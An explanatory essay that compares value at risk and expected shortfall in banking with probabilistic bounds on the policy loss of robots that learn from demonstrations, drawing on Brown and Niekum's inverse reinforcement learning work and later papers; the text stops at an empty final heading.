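# Value at risk in finance and high-confidence bounds on AI policy loss

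## Value at risk, and how it came to be applied to learned policies

Value at risk (VaR) is the amount that a portfolio's losses will stay within, over a fixed period and with a fixed probability. In an example from the RiskMetrics Group's *Risk Management* (1999), a one-day 95% VaR of $11 million means that the holder should expect to lose more than $11 million on only about one day in 20. Banks have used VaR since the late 1980s, and since the late 1990s regulators have let them use it to set part of their capital. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses it to bound how far a machine that learns by watching a person may fall short of what that person wanted.

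### VaR and expected shortfall on one table

Suppose a trading desk's daily loss follows the distribution below. A profit counts as a negative loss.

| Loss on the day ($ million) | Probability | Probability of a loss this large or smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 25% | 85% |
| 4 | 10% | 95% |
| 10 | 4% | 99% |
| 50 | 1% | 100% |

The VaR at level α is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability α. In symbols, for an uncertain loss Z:

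VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α

The 95% VaR is $4 million, because the last column first reaches 95% in the $4 million row. The 99% VaR is $10 million.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1−α of cases. Machine-learning researchers usually call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At the 95% level, the worst 5% of cases consist of four percentage points at $10 million and one at $50 million, so the expected shortfall is (4 × 10 + 1 × 50) / 5 = $18 million. If the level falls inside a row, only part of that row counts. At the 90% level, the worst 10% of cases include five of the ten percentage points at $4 million, so the expected shortfall is (5 × 4 + 4 × 10 + 1 × 50) / 10 = $11 million, while the VaR is still $4 million.

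If the worst loss were $500 million instead of $50 million, the 95% VaR would still be $4 million, but the 95% expected shortfall would rise to $108 million.

### From a daily report to a rule on capital

J.P. Morgan developed its version of VaR because its chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, could not tell how much risk the bank was running. Weatherstone had come up through the foreign-exchange desk, but according to Nocera (2009), in *Risk Mismanagement*, he did not know whether the risk in the bank's stock portfolio cancelled the risk in its bonds or made it worse. Each desk measured risk in its own way, and the measures could not be combined. Holton (2002), in *History of Value-at-Risk*, gives the example of sensitivities to the price of crude oil and to the yen, which cannot be added together. But a dollar loss at a fixed probability means the same thing for oil, for yen and for the whole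 bank.

In Holton's account, the system covered several hundred risk factors, the market prices and rates that affected the value of the bank's positions. Each day the trading units e-mailed in how sensitive their positions were to each factor. The bank totalled these sensitivities and combined them with a matrix of how the factors varied together, estimated from historical data, to calculate the standard deviation of the whole portfolio's value. The bank assumed that this value followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), so it could calculate the 95% VaR directly from the standard deviation. If the average change is zero, the 95% VaR is about 1.645 standard deviations.

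From 1990, the VaR figures went into a report for the bank's 4:15 p.m. treasury meeting, and from there to Weatherstone. The "415 report" showed each desk's estimated profit or loss and its risk, with firm-wide figures for both. Till Guldimann, who ran the team behind it, told Nocera that the work had taken around seven years. J.P. Morgan was not the first to use such a measure. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission had set capital charges for securities firms that were meant to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses from a 30-day liquidation. Holton considers that a rudimentary VaR, though nobody used the name.

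Unlike other banks, J.P. Morgan gave its method away. Clients saw the system at a research conference in 1993 and asked to buy it. The bank did not want to sell software, so Guldimann proposed publishing the method instead. In October 1994 the bank released RiskMetrics, a fifty-page technical document with free data on roughly twenty markets, according to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the RiskMetrics Group's later restatement of the method. Nocera quotes Guldimann as explaining that publishing the method made it a market standard and improved the bank's image. The bank spun off its RiskMetrics group as a separate company in 1998. Holton credits RiskMetrics with bringing VaR to a wide audience but does not consider it a technical advance, because its mathematics was arguably cruder than that of measures already in print.

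As a side effect, people began to confuse VaR with RiskMetrics. *Return to RiskMetrics* distinguishes the two. VaR is a risk measure, a percentile of a distribution of losses. RiskMetrics is a model that produces such a distribution. It assumes that returns on the risk factors are normal and that a weighted average of past returns gives the best estimate of volatility. Showing that market returns are not normal reveals a fault in the model, but doesn't settle whether a percentile is the right thing to compute. The distinction matters here because Brown and Niekum borrowed only the measure and got their distribution of losses from a different source.

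Regulators took up VaR soon after the banks did. The 1988 accord of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from the major economies, set minimum capital against credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. The accord did not specifically address losses from changes in market prices, so in 1993 the Committee proposed a fixed formula to cover them. Holton reports that commentators saw this as a step backwards, since many banks already had their own models, most of which allowed for diversification.

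The Committee gave way. Its amendment of January 1996, as the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision (1996) summarised it in a press release that December, offered banks a choice between a standardised method and their own internal models. It was to take effect by the end of 1997 at the latest. The terms for internal models appear in the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). A bank had to compute VaR every day, at the 99% level, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, from at least one year of data. It then had to hold capital equal to the higher of two amounts:

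- the previous day's VaR;
- three times the average daily VaR over the preceding sixty business days.

Take a bank whose VaR stood at $35 million yesterday and averaged $20 million over the sixty days. It needs $60 million.

Banks complained that the factor of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no factor at all. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision replied by listing the models' weaknesses. Large price moves are more common than a normal distribution implies, and volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. End-of-day positions leave out trading during the day. Models cannot adequately capture exceptional events, and many use shortcuts to value options. So even when the Committee wrote VaR into the capital rules, it did not rely on the figure alone. It multiplied VaR by three and provided for a further surcharge on banks whose models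 performed badly against outcomes. Many years later, it moved to expected shortfall.

### A robot that learns from demonstrations

Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. They argue that before anyone deploys it, there should be a high-confidence bound on how much worse its way of lifting is than the best way, by the demonstrator's standards. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

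Four terms make this precise. A policy is a rule that tells an agent, here the robot, which action to take in each situation. A reward function is a scoring of situations that stands for what the demonstrator wants, and the robot does not observe it. The expected return of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Policy loss is the expected return of the best policy under the true reward function minus that of the policy under judgement. Write V(π, R) for the expected return of policy π under reward function R, and R* for the true reward function. Then:

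policy loss of π = max over all policies π′ of V(π′, R*) − V(π, R*)

Researchers also call this quantity expected value difference or regret. It is never negative, because no policy does better than the best one.

The loss has to be bounded because the reward function R* is unknown. If R* were known, an engineer could compute the loss or install the best policy. The robot has only the demonstrations, and many reward functions fit them.

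Part of the reason is that policy loss depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the policy loss ten times as large, so one can make the loss of any imperfect policy as large or as small as one likes by choosing the multiplier. To fix the scale, Brown and Niekum adopt the convention that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, with weights whose absolute values add up to one.

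That still leaves infinitely many candidates. Suppose a nurse cares about jolts to the patient and minutes taken. Each jolt adds a penalty of w and each minute adds 1 − w, so the weights add up to one. With an ordinary patient, a careful lift averages 1 jolt and 4 minutes, and a quick lift averages 3 jolts and 2 minutes. The careful lift's penalty is w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 3w and the quick lift's is 3w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + w, so the careful lift is better whenever w is above 0.5. The nurse always lifts carefully. If the nurse never makes a mistake, the demonstrations reveal only that w is above 0.5. It could be 0.51 or 0.99, and watching a hundred more ordinary lifts would not narrow the range.

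The uncertainty about w begins to matter when the robot meets a patient unlike those in the demonstrations. Suppose that, with a heavy patient, the careful lift causes 2 jolts and takes 10 minutes, while the quick lift causes 5 jolts and takes 4 minutes. The careful lift now has a cost of 10 − 8w and the quick lift a cost of 4 + w, so the careful lift is better only when w is above two thirds. A robot that lifts heavy patients quickly has a policy loss of zero if w is below two thirds. Above that point its loss is 9w − 6, which rises towards 3 as w approaches 1. The robot's loss is a definite number, but nobody can work it out from the nurse's demonstrations, because they are consistent with all of these values.

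Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning weighs the candidate reward functions by inferring a probability distribution over them from demonstrations. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each reward function seemed beforehand, and updates it with the demonstrations to get the posterior. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior and assume a demonstrator who favours better actions but doesn't always choose the best one, so a reward function that makes the nurse's choices look poor becomes unlikely rather than impossible.

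In the invented case, with a uniform prior and a nurse who never errs, the posterior is uniform over all w between 0.5 and 1. Each w implies a policy loss, so the posterior also gives a distribution over losses, and VaR is defined on it as it was for the trading desk. With probability 95%, w is at most 0.975, so the quick policy has a 95% VaR of 9 × 0.975 − 6 = 2.775 and an expected shortfall of about 2.89. Lifting heavy patients carefully also risks a loss, because the nurse may think it isn't worth the extra minutes, but its 95% VaR is only 1.275, which makes it the safer policy on this measure. VaR can't be calculated this way for realistic tasks, so Brown and Niekum estimate the quantile from reward functions sampled from the posterior.

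### Portfolio and policy side by side

| | Bank | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| What is under judgement | a portfolio | a policy |
| What is uncertain | coming price moves | which reward function is the demonstrator's |
| Source of the probabilities | past prices and a model of them | demonstrations, a prior and a model of how the demonstrator chooses |
| The loss | fall in market value | shortfall in expected return from the best policy |
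| Period | one day, or ten for capital | the whole deployment |
| Unit | dollars | units of a normalised reward |
| When the loss becomes known | the next day | usually never |

Relative VaR is closer to policy loss than plain VaR is. The RiskMetrics Group defines it as the bound on how far a portfolio will fall short of a benchmark, such as the index against which investors often judge a fund manager. The two measures can rank portfolios in opposite orders. In the sample report in the group's guide, a global bond portfolio has the lowest VaR of three portfolios, at 5% of its value over a month, and the highest relative VaR, at 4%. Policy loss is also a shortfall against a benchmark, the best policy. Unlike an index, which anyone can look up and a good manager may beat, the best policy depends on the hidden reward function, so the benchmark is as uncertain as the shortfall.

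The main difference between the two settings is what the probabilities describe. For the trading desk, each row in the earlier table of losses is an outcome that can happen on a given day, and a different one may happen the next. If the table is right, the desk will lose more than $4 million on about fifty of every thousand trading days, and the bank can hold capital to get through those days.

Each row can also stand for a group of reward functions, with the policy loss in the first column and the group's posterior probability in the second. Only one row contains the true reward function, which was fixed before the robot started work. If it is the bottom row, the policy loss stays at 50 however long the robot runs, even though a loss of zero had a probability of 60%. A thousand robots running the same policy for the same demonstrator would all have the same loss. The 5% beyond the bound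 is therefore a degree of belief about one fixed fact, whereas for the bank it is the rate at which bad days should occur.

The probabilities behind a bank's VaR can be subjective too. Holton points out that Harry Markowitz, who laid the mathematical groundwork for VaR in the 1950s, wanted to combine statistics with "the judgment of practical men". Holton argues that, on such a view, it makes no sense to call a VaR figure accurate or inaccurate. But even a bank whose probabilities are pure judgement can compare them with a new loss every day. A robot's designers get no such series from a single deployment, so they need many separate tasks whose true reward functions they know. When Brown and Niekum measured how often their bounds held, they did so in simulation, on sets of 200 random grid worlds with reward functions they had generated.

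## The case for a quantile bound

A VaR bound on policy loss is easy to state: given the demonstrations, there is a 95% probability that the robot's policy falls short of the best policy by no more than a stated amount. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest dividing the loss by the best policy's return, so that a bound of 5% means the robot collects at least 95% of that return. This works only if the best return is positive. Researchers also like VaR because they can compute it from a handful of demonstrations and because it is much less pessimistic than a worst-case bound. Another argument, from finance, is that a few extreme scenarios barely change it.

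### The worst case, for comparison

Brown and Niekum began with a bound that uses no probabilities over reward functions at all. Write μ(π) for the expected feature counts of a policy, meaning how much of each feature it accumulates on average, with later amounts discounted. The reward is a weighted sum of features, so the policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of its feature counts. If the demonstrator acts optimally and has feature counts μ*, then:

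policy loss of π = w · (μ* − μ(π))

The absolute values of the weights w add up to one, so the most damaging choice of w puts all the weight on the feature where the demonstrator and the robot differ most. The worst-case bound is the size of that difference.

Suppose that the nurse from the earlier example also demonstrates how to lift a heavy patient, with 2 jolts in 10 minutes. The robot's quick lift has 5 jolts and takes 4 minutes. The two lifts differ by 3 jolts and 6 minutes, so the worst-case bound is 6. But that bound comes from a reward function that gives the robot a point for every minute the lift lasts and gives jolts zero weight. If jolts and minutes can only be penalties, the new demonstration implies that w, the penalty per jolt, is above two thirds, and the quick lift has a 95% VaR of 2.85.

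The careful lift is consistent with the theory that the nurse enjoys long lifts, since it is the longer of the two. In the invented case, the prior rules that theory out. In a realistic task, the nurse's other options would also be evidence against it, because someone who wanted lifts to last could move even more slowly. The worst-case bound doesn't use the actions the demonstrator didn't choose. It also requires complete demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator, and enough of them to estimate μ* well.

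### From demonstrations to a bound

Brown and Niekum's own method starts with a model of how the demonstrator chooses. For a candidate reward function R, let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on. The model is a softmax, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a in s, given R) = exp(c·Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(c·Q(s, b)) over all available actions b)

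The confidence parameter c represents how much the designers trust the demonstrator. At c = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as c grows its choices approach optimal. If two actions differ by 0.1 in Q, a demonstrator with c = 10 takes the better one 73% of the time, and one with c = 100 almost always does. Multiplying these probabilities over all the demonstrated choices gives the likelihood of the demonstrations under R. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability of R is proportional to that likelihood.

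Nobody can list every reward function, so the program samples them using Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step it changes the current weights slightly, keeping the sum of their absolute values at one, and solves for the best policy under the new weights to get their likelihood. It always accepts weights that make the demonstrations more likely, and sometimes accepts worse ones, though less often the worse they are. In the long run, it samples each region of reward functions in proportion to the region's posterior probability. For the grid worlds, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th of the rest, which left 495 reward functions. They name the amount of computation as a main drawback, since every step requires solving a planning problem.

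The program then calculates the policy's loss under each sampled reward function as if that function were the true one. The policy can come from anywhere, including an engineer's hand. Sorting the losses from smallest to largest gives Y₁ to Y_N, and the bound is one entry in this list, Y_k, with

k = Nα + z·√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

where z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ, or 1.645 for δ = 0.05.

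With N = 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the obvious estimate of the 95% VaR is the 950th smallest loss, but this may be too low because a random sample may contain too few bad cases. The number of samples that fall below the true VaR varies around 950 with a standard deviation of about 6.9. The formula adds a margin of 1.645 standard deviations and subtracts 0.5, giving 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, which rounds up to k = 961. The 961st smallest loss is at or above the true VaR with a probability of roughly 95%.

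This calculation assumes that the samples are independent, but each reward function in the walk resembles the one before it, which is why Brown and Niekum kept only every 20th. Suppose that 1,000 samples carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. For N = 100 the formula gives 95 + 3.6 − 0.5 = 98.1, so k = 99, the second-largest of the 100 losses. That corresponds to about the 990th entry in the full list of 1,000. Using the 961st entry would give about 70% confidence, not 95%. With fewer than 59 independent samples, even the largest loss falls below the true VaR more than 5% of the time, so no entry gives a bound with 95% confidence.

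The level α refers to the uncertainty about the reward function that remains after the demonstrations, which usually only more or better-chosen demonstrations will reduce. The error probability δ refers to the sampling, and running the program longer can shrink the margin it requires. Neither accounts for a wrong model. If the demonstrator cares about something missing from the list of features, or makes more mistakes than c implies, every sample comes from the wrong distribution. Brown and Niekum found that setting c too high often made their bounds too low.

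### Grid worlds and a motorway

Brown and Niekum ran their main test on 200 random worlds, each a 9-by-9 grid with eight kinds of terrain whose values were hidden. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. The researchers drew the terrain values at random and generated 100-step demonstrations from the best policy. They compared their bound with the tightest earlier guarantee, published by Syed and Schapire in 2008. This Hoeffding-style bound limits how far an average over a few demonstrations can stray from the true average, whatever the distribution. It holds only for certain learning algorithms, so they used one of those to produce the policy being evaluated.

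| Demonstrations | 0.95-VaR bound | 0.99-VaR bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9372 | 1.1428 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.2532 | 0.2937 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.1328 | 0.1535 | 47.53 |
| 23,146 | – | – | 0.9372 |

The older bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach the figure that the 0.95-VaR bound reaches with one. The best and worst terrain can differ by at most 1 per step, and with the discounting in this test, a difference of 1 at every step adds up to 10, so no policy in these worlds can have a loss above 10. The older bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, and with fewer than 204 it rules out no possible loss. The 0.95-VaR bound was at or above the true loss in 98% of the worlds, and the 0.99-VaR bound in all of them.

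The conditions favoured VaR, however. The hidden weights came from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior, and the demonstrator was as reliable as the model assumed. Syed and Schapire's guarantee needs no prior, which explains part of the gap between one demonstration and 23,146. Brown and Niekum also tested the VaR bounds on deliberately bad policies, which they made by changing the best policy's action to a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With nine demonstrations, the bounds still held in more than 95% of the worlds, but with one, all except the 0.99-VaR bound became less reliable as the policies got worse.

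In a second test, Brown and Niekum used a simulated motorway to check whether the bound could rank policies correctly. A car moves faster than the surrounding traffic and can stay in its lane or switch left or right. The reward depends on whether the car collides and on which lane it is in, including the verges on either side. They supplied one 100-step demonstration that changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. They then computed bounds for three policies, averaging over 20 repetitions.

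| Policy | Collisions | 0.95-VaR bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

VaR ranks the policies correctly. The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last of the three, below even the policy that aims at other cars, because the safe driver differs most from the demonstrator in a single feature. It spends most of its time in the right lane, whereas the demonstrator used every lane. Collisions are rarer than lane positions, so they barely affect the bound. The softmax likelihood used for VaR corrects for this, because a demonstrator who didn't mind collisions would not have steered around every car.

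This is good evidence for using the posterior, but it doesn't favour a quantile over other summaries of the posterior. Averaging the same sampled losses, or the worst 5% of them, might have produced the same order. Brown and Niekum chose VaR because it is well known, easy to compute from samples, and a probabilistic counterpart to the worst-case bound. They list CVaR, the tail average, among the measures that could replace it. The reasons to prefer the quantile to the tail average come from finance.

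### How far one extreme case moves the figure

A bank doesn't know its portfolio's loss distribution and has to estimate it before applying any risk measure. In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) therefore study the two steps together. They took 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives at Société Générale and calculated a 99% VaR of $8.887 million and a similar 99% expected shortfall of $9.291 million. They then added one more scenario and recalculated both figures.

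If the extra loss is $20 million, their formula implies that expected shortfall rises by about $1.1 million, or 12%. If it is $100 million, expected shortfall nearly doubles. VaR rises only to the next loss in the sorted list, however large the extra loss is.

Cont and colleagues proved that this conflict holds for all measures that average the quantiles of a distribution with fixed weights, including VaR and expected shortfall. Such a measure is subadditive, meaning that the risk it assigns to a combination never exceeds the sum of the risks it assigns to the parts, only if it gives worse losses at least as much weight as milder ones. It must then give some weight to the most extreme losses, so its estimate from raw data is not robust, meaning that a small change in the distribution can produce a large change in the estimate. They suggest that this may explain why many practitioners were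 reluctant to adopt coherent measures.

VaR's robustness has limits too. It holds only for a quantile taken from the raw data. If a bank first fits a normal distribution and calculates VaR from it, one outlier moves the figure by an amount that grows with the square of the outlier's size. Brown and Niekum's method avoids this problem because it takes its quantile directly from the sampled losses. Robustness also requires that the distribution have no gap at the quantile. The trading desk in the first table of losses has such a gap at the 95% level. Shifting a tenth of a percentage point of probability from the $4 million row to the $50 million row raises the 95% VaR from $4 million to $10 million, but raises expected shortfall only from $18 million to $18.8 million. A posterior could well have a gap of this kind, for example if the demonstrations fit two quite different accounts of what the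 person wants.

Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013), in *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords*, argue from the position of a regulator. Two banks with the same portfolio may use different models, both approved by the regulator, but they should have to hold about the same capital. Otherwise a bank could lower its requirement by switching to a more lenient model. Regulators can't count on data to show which model is right, because even 5,000 daily observations, about twenty years' worth, are often too few to tell how heavy the tail of the losses is. They compare the regulator's problem to setting speed limits, which American states set near the speed that 85% of drivers stay within. Officials can measure that speed on the road without a theory of driving.

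Kou and colleagues answer the complaint that VaR disregards the tail with median shortfall, which is the median of the losses beyond VaR, whereas expected shortfall is their mean. The 99% median shortfall equals the 99.5% VaR, so a bank that wants to know about the losses beyond its 99% VaR can report a higher quantile. Kou and colleagues compared the two measures on four loss distributions with the same mean and variance but different tails. At the 99.6% level, expected shortfall varied by 1.44 standard deviations across the distributions and median shortfall by 0.75. Median shortfall is also harder to corrupt, since with 1,000 observations it takes six corrupted additions to push the 99% median shortfall arbitrarily high and only one to do the same to expected shortfall.

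*Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (2008) also shows that in a small sample, one asset can outperform all the others purely by luck. An optimiser that minimises a coherent measure can then reduce the apparent risk without limit. But the paper leaves open whether other measures have the same defect, so this counts less in VaR's favour than the results on single outliers. He, Kou and Peng (2022) write in *Risk Measures, Robustness, Elicitability, and Backtesting* that the choice of a risk measure remains "a controversial issue".

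The robustness argument is weaker for policy loss than for portfolios, because normalising the reward limits how bad a sample can be. In the grid worlds, no sampled loss can exceed 10. Even so, the worst 5% of 495 samples are only about 25, and if one of them had a loss of 10 instead of 1, the 95% CVaR would rise by 0.36, which is large relative to a bound of 0.94. The VaR would not change if both values lay beyond it. Whether this insensitivity is an advantage depends on why the sample is extreme. If the random walk has strayed or the model of the demonstrator is too crude, the designers are better off with a figure that barely reacts, but if the demonstrations really are consistent with the reward function behind the extreme loss, they would presumably want to know.

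### Choosing what to ask

A robot can also use its VaR estimates to decide where it needs help. Brown and colleagues compute the VaR for each possible starting situation, using the policy that is best under the most probable reward function. The robot asks for a demonstration in the situation with the highest VaR, updates the posterior and repeats until the highest VaR is below a threshold.

With most earlier methods, the robot asks about the states where it is most uncertain, even if a mistake there would do little harm. In one small grid, a robot using such a method asked its second question about a cell next to blue terrain of unknown value. It could not avoid the blue terrain from that cell, so the answer was of little use. With the VaR method, the robot asked about a cell next to yellow terrain, where its choice of action mattered.

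Brown and colleagues also tried queries in which the robot shows a stretch of its own behaviour and the person marks the good and bad parts. The robot learned more per query with a method that maximises expected information, but that method took 866 seconds to generate each query, compared with a hundredth of a second for VaR. VaR's advantage over random queries was modest where almost any situation was informative, and much larger in a world with few informative starting points. In a separate test on a similar world, where the robot could start anywhere, random queries took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as VaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

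A robot also learned to place a vase in the middle of a cluttered table and a spoon in a bowl. The loss was the distance between the robot's placement and the demonstrator's, which anyone can judge. On average over 100 simulated trials, the 0.95-VaR bound stayed above the largest error in 200 test arrangements, and it tightened as the robot received more demonstrations.

VaR figures need to be more accurate for certifying a policy than for choosing questions. If every figure were half its true value, the robot would still ask the same question next, but it would stop asking too early.

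### The same criterion with unknown dynamics

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records without trying anything out, has a similar debate. Here the designers know the reward function but not how the world responds to actions, so the posterior is over transition probabilities. Researchers often look for the policy that maximizes the return it will reach with, say, 95% probability. This percentile criterion is VaR applied to returns. They usually approximate it by constructing a region around the estimated transition probabilities that contains the true ones with 95% probability, then choosing the policy with the highest return under the worst case in that region.

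Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that using the worst point in the confidence region is needlessly pessimistic. In their example, an action has three possible outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, with estimated probabilities of 48%, 48% and 4%. At 80% confidence, the worst point in the region gives a return of 0.025, whereas the percentile itself is 0.17. The region covers errors in every direction, including those that don't affect the return, such as errors in how the probability divides between the two outcomes worth 0.25. The excess width grows with the number of states. By the paper's formula, with 50 states and 95% confidence, the region is about five times as wide as it needs to be in at least one direction.

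Finding the best policy by the percentile criterion is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact solution for large problems. Lobo and colleagues instead apply VaR one state at a time, which gives a lower bound on the percentile. To guarantee the bound overall, they have to divide the permitted error among the states, so with 50 states a 5% risk becomes 0.1% in each, which brings back some of the pessimism. At the 95% level, their method had the highest score in three of four test problems, though one of the three leads was within the margin of error. In a pest-control problem, its 5th-percentile return was −4,577, against −5,408 for the best of the region-based methods. In an inventory problem, it scored 458.0, against 460.6 for a method called Soft-Robust. Because the score was the percentile itself, these results show that the method is good at what it optimises but leave open whether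 a percentile is the right goal.

### Guarantees in newer work

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 offer a different kind of guarantee. The closest to Brown and Niekum's setting is *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which keeps the posterior and the softmax demonstrator. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the policy is close to the best one. The proof depends on how much the robot can learn from a question to the expert. If the robot's action in some state is probably fine but has a real chance of being poor, the two possibilities imply different behaviour by the expert, so watching the expert in that state must yield at least a certain amount of information.

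Other papers bound the error in the inferred reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits that error into a part from estimating the expert's policy and a part from estimating long-run returns. The result assumes coverage, meaning that the data include enough of the states and actions the calculation relies on. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the squared error in the reward parameters falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

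In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on policy loss from what their learner infers about the reward. The learner chooses the environment for each expert demonstration, for instance by changing the weight of an object that a robot has to handle. The researchers construct a confidence set, a region that contains the expert's reward parameters with high probability, and use it to show that policy loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes about ten times as many demonstrations, compared with a hundred times as many for Syed and Schapire's. Unlike the probability in VaR, the probability in this guarantee is how often the procedure succeeds over repeated sets of demonstrations. It holds for any reward function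 in the class and needs no prior.

The guarantee does need other assumptions, some of which Brown and Niekum also make. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the expert must choose by a softmax rule with a parameter, the counterpart of c, that the learner knows. If the expert follows this rule only approximately, Villin and colleagues add an error term proportional to the deviation. The guarantee also holds only after a warm-up, once the demonstrations have revealed enough about every aspect of the reward that can be learned from the environments. The amount required grows with the fourth power of the length of the task, although a much shorter warm-up was sufficient in their experiments. A robot that has seen a single demonstration is unlikely to have completed the warm-up. A posterior quantile gives its designers a figure at that stage, but the figure depends heavily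 on the prior.

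## The case for averaging the tail

Unlike VaR, expected shortfall rises with the size of the losses in the tail. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the difference with a robot that can run either of two controllers, the programs that direct its movements.

| Probability | Cost with controller A | Cost with controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.99 |
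| 20% | 3 | 10,000,000,000 |

The 70% VaR is 2 for controller A and 1.99 for controller B. A robot that minimises VaR would therefore choose B, even though B has a one-in-five chance of a cost of ten billion. The 70% expected shortfall is about 2.67 for A and 6.7 billion for B.

Few people would set the level as low as 70%, and the 95% VaR ranks these two controllers correctly. But the 95% VaR would miss the same disaster if its probability were 4% instead of 20%.

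### Four axioms and a deposit

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit money before deployment, to cover whatever costs the robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the agency's measure of the risk. They use this device to justify axioms that Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath had proposed for finance in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). Write ρ(Z) for the deposit that the agency demands for an uncertain cost Z. A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

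- **Monotonicity:** if Z is never higher than Z′, whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A car that costs less than another in both sun and rain should not need a larger deposit.
- **Translation invariance:** ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c. If the robot will also incur a fixed fee of $100, the owner deposits $100 more.
- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(bZ) = b·ρ(Z) for any b ≥ 0. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the deposit by 100 and changes nothing else.
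- **Subadditivity:** ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots together need no more than their two separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly.

Some popular measures violate even the first axiom. One is the mean cost plus its variance, which roboticists often use. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four circumstances. The first never costs more than the second, but its mean plus variance is higher (3.75 against about 3.44) because its costs are more spread out. VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity, so the VaR of two robots together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs.

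Majumdar and Pavone add two more axioms. The first is that if two costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit should equal the sum of the separate ones, because neither cost offsets the other. The second is that two costs with the same distribution should need the same deposit. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of expected shortfalls at different levels.

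Those weighted averages include both the expected cost and the worst case, so the axioms don't settle how cautious to be, and an agency could satisfy all six while measuring risk by expected cost alone. VaR's failure in the table of controllers also has little to do with subadditivity, the one axiom it breaks. It fails there because it doesn't account for the size of the largest cost. The argument for expected shortfall therefore needs a second premise, that rare large losses deserve extra weight.

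It is also unclear how far the deposit argument applies to policy loss. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money, whereas policy loss is in units of normalised reward, and nobody can set reward aside to compensate a patient for jolts. They also doubt that subadditivity makes sense for low-level control. For example, a humanoid robot may have to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target at the same time. It can't do the two separately, so there are no separate risks to compare with the joint risk.

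Expected shortfall can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a plan leads, with equal probability, to one of two situations. In the first, the cost is 12 with probability one third and −12 otherwise. In the second, the cost is zero. An agency that averages the worst two thirds of cases would demand a deposit of 3 today, but would demand nothing in either situation once it knew which had arisen. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working back from the end, but they concede that the result is harder to interpret. When the uncertainty is about the reward function, this inconsistency arises only if the robot learns more about the reward during deployment.

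### A worst case over probabilities

Every coherent measure is also a worst-case expectation. For each one there is a set of probability distributions P such that:

ρ(Z) = max over all p in P of the expected value of Z under p

The measure is the expected cost if the set contains only the original distribution, and the worst case if the set contains every distribution. For expected shortfall at level α, the set contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/(1−α) times its original probability, which is 20 times at the 95% level.

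In the trading desk's table, the most damaging distribution of this kind raises the probability of the $50 million loss from 1% to 20% and the probability of the $10 million loss from 4% to 80%. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = $18 million, which equals the expected shortfall found before.

If a learned policy's 95% expected shortfall is 0.5, its expected policy loss is at most 0.5 even if the posterior understates the probability of some reward functions by a factor of up to 20. The bound doesn't cover reward functions to which the posterior assigns zero probability, because 20 times zero is still zero.

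### Why expected shortfall is easier to minimise

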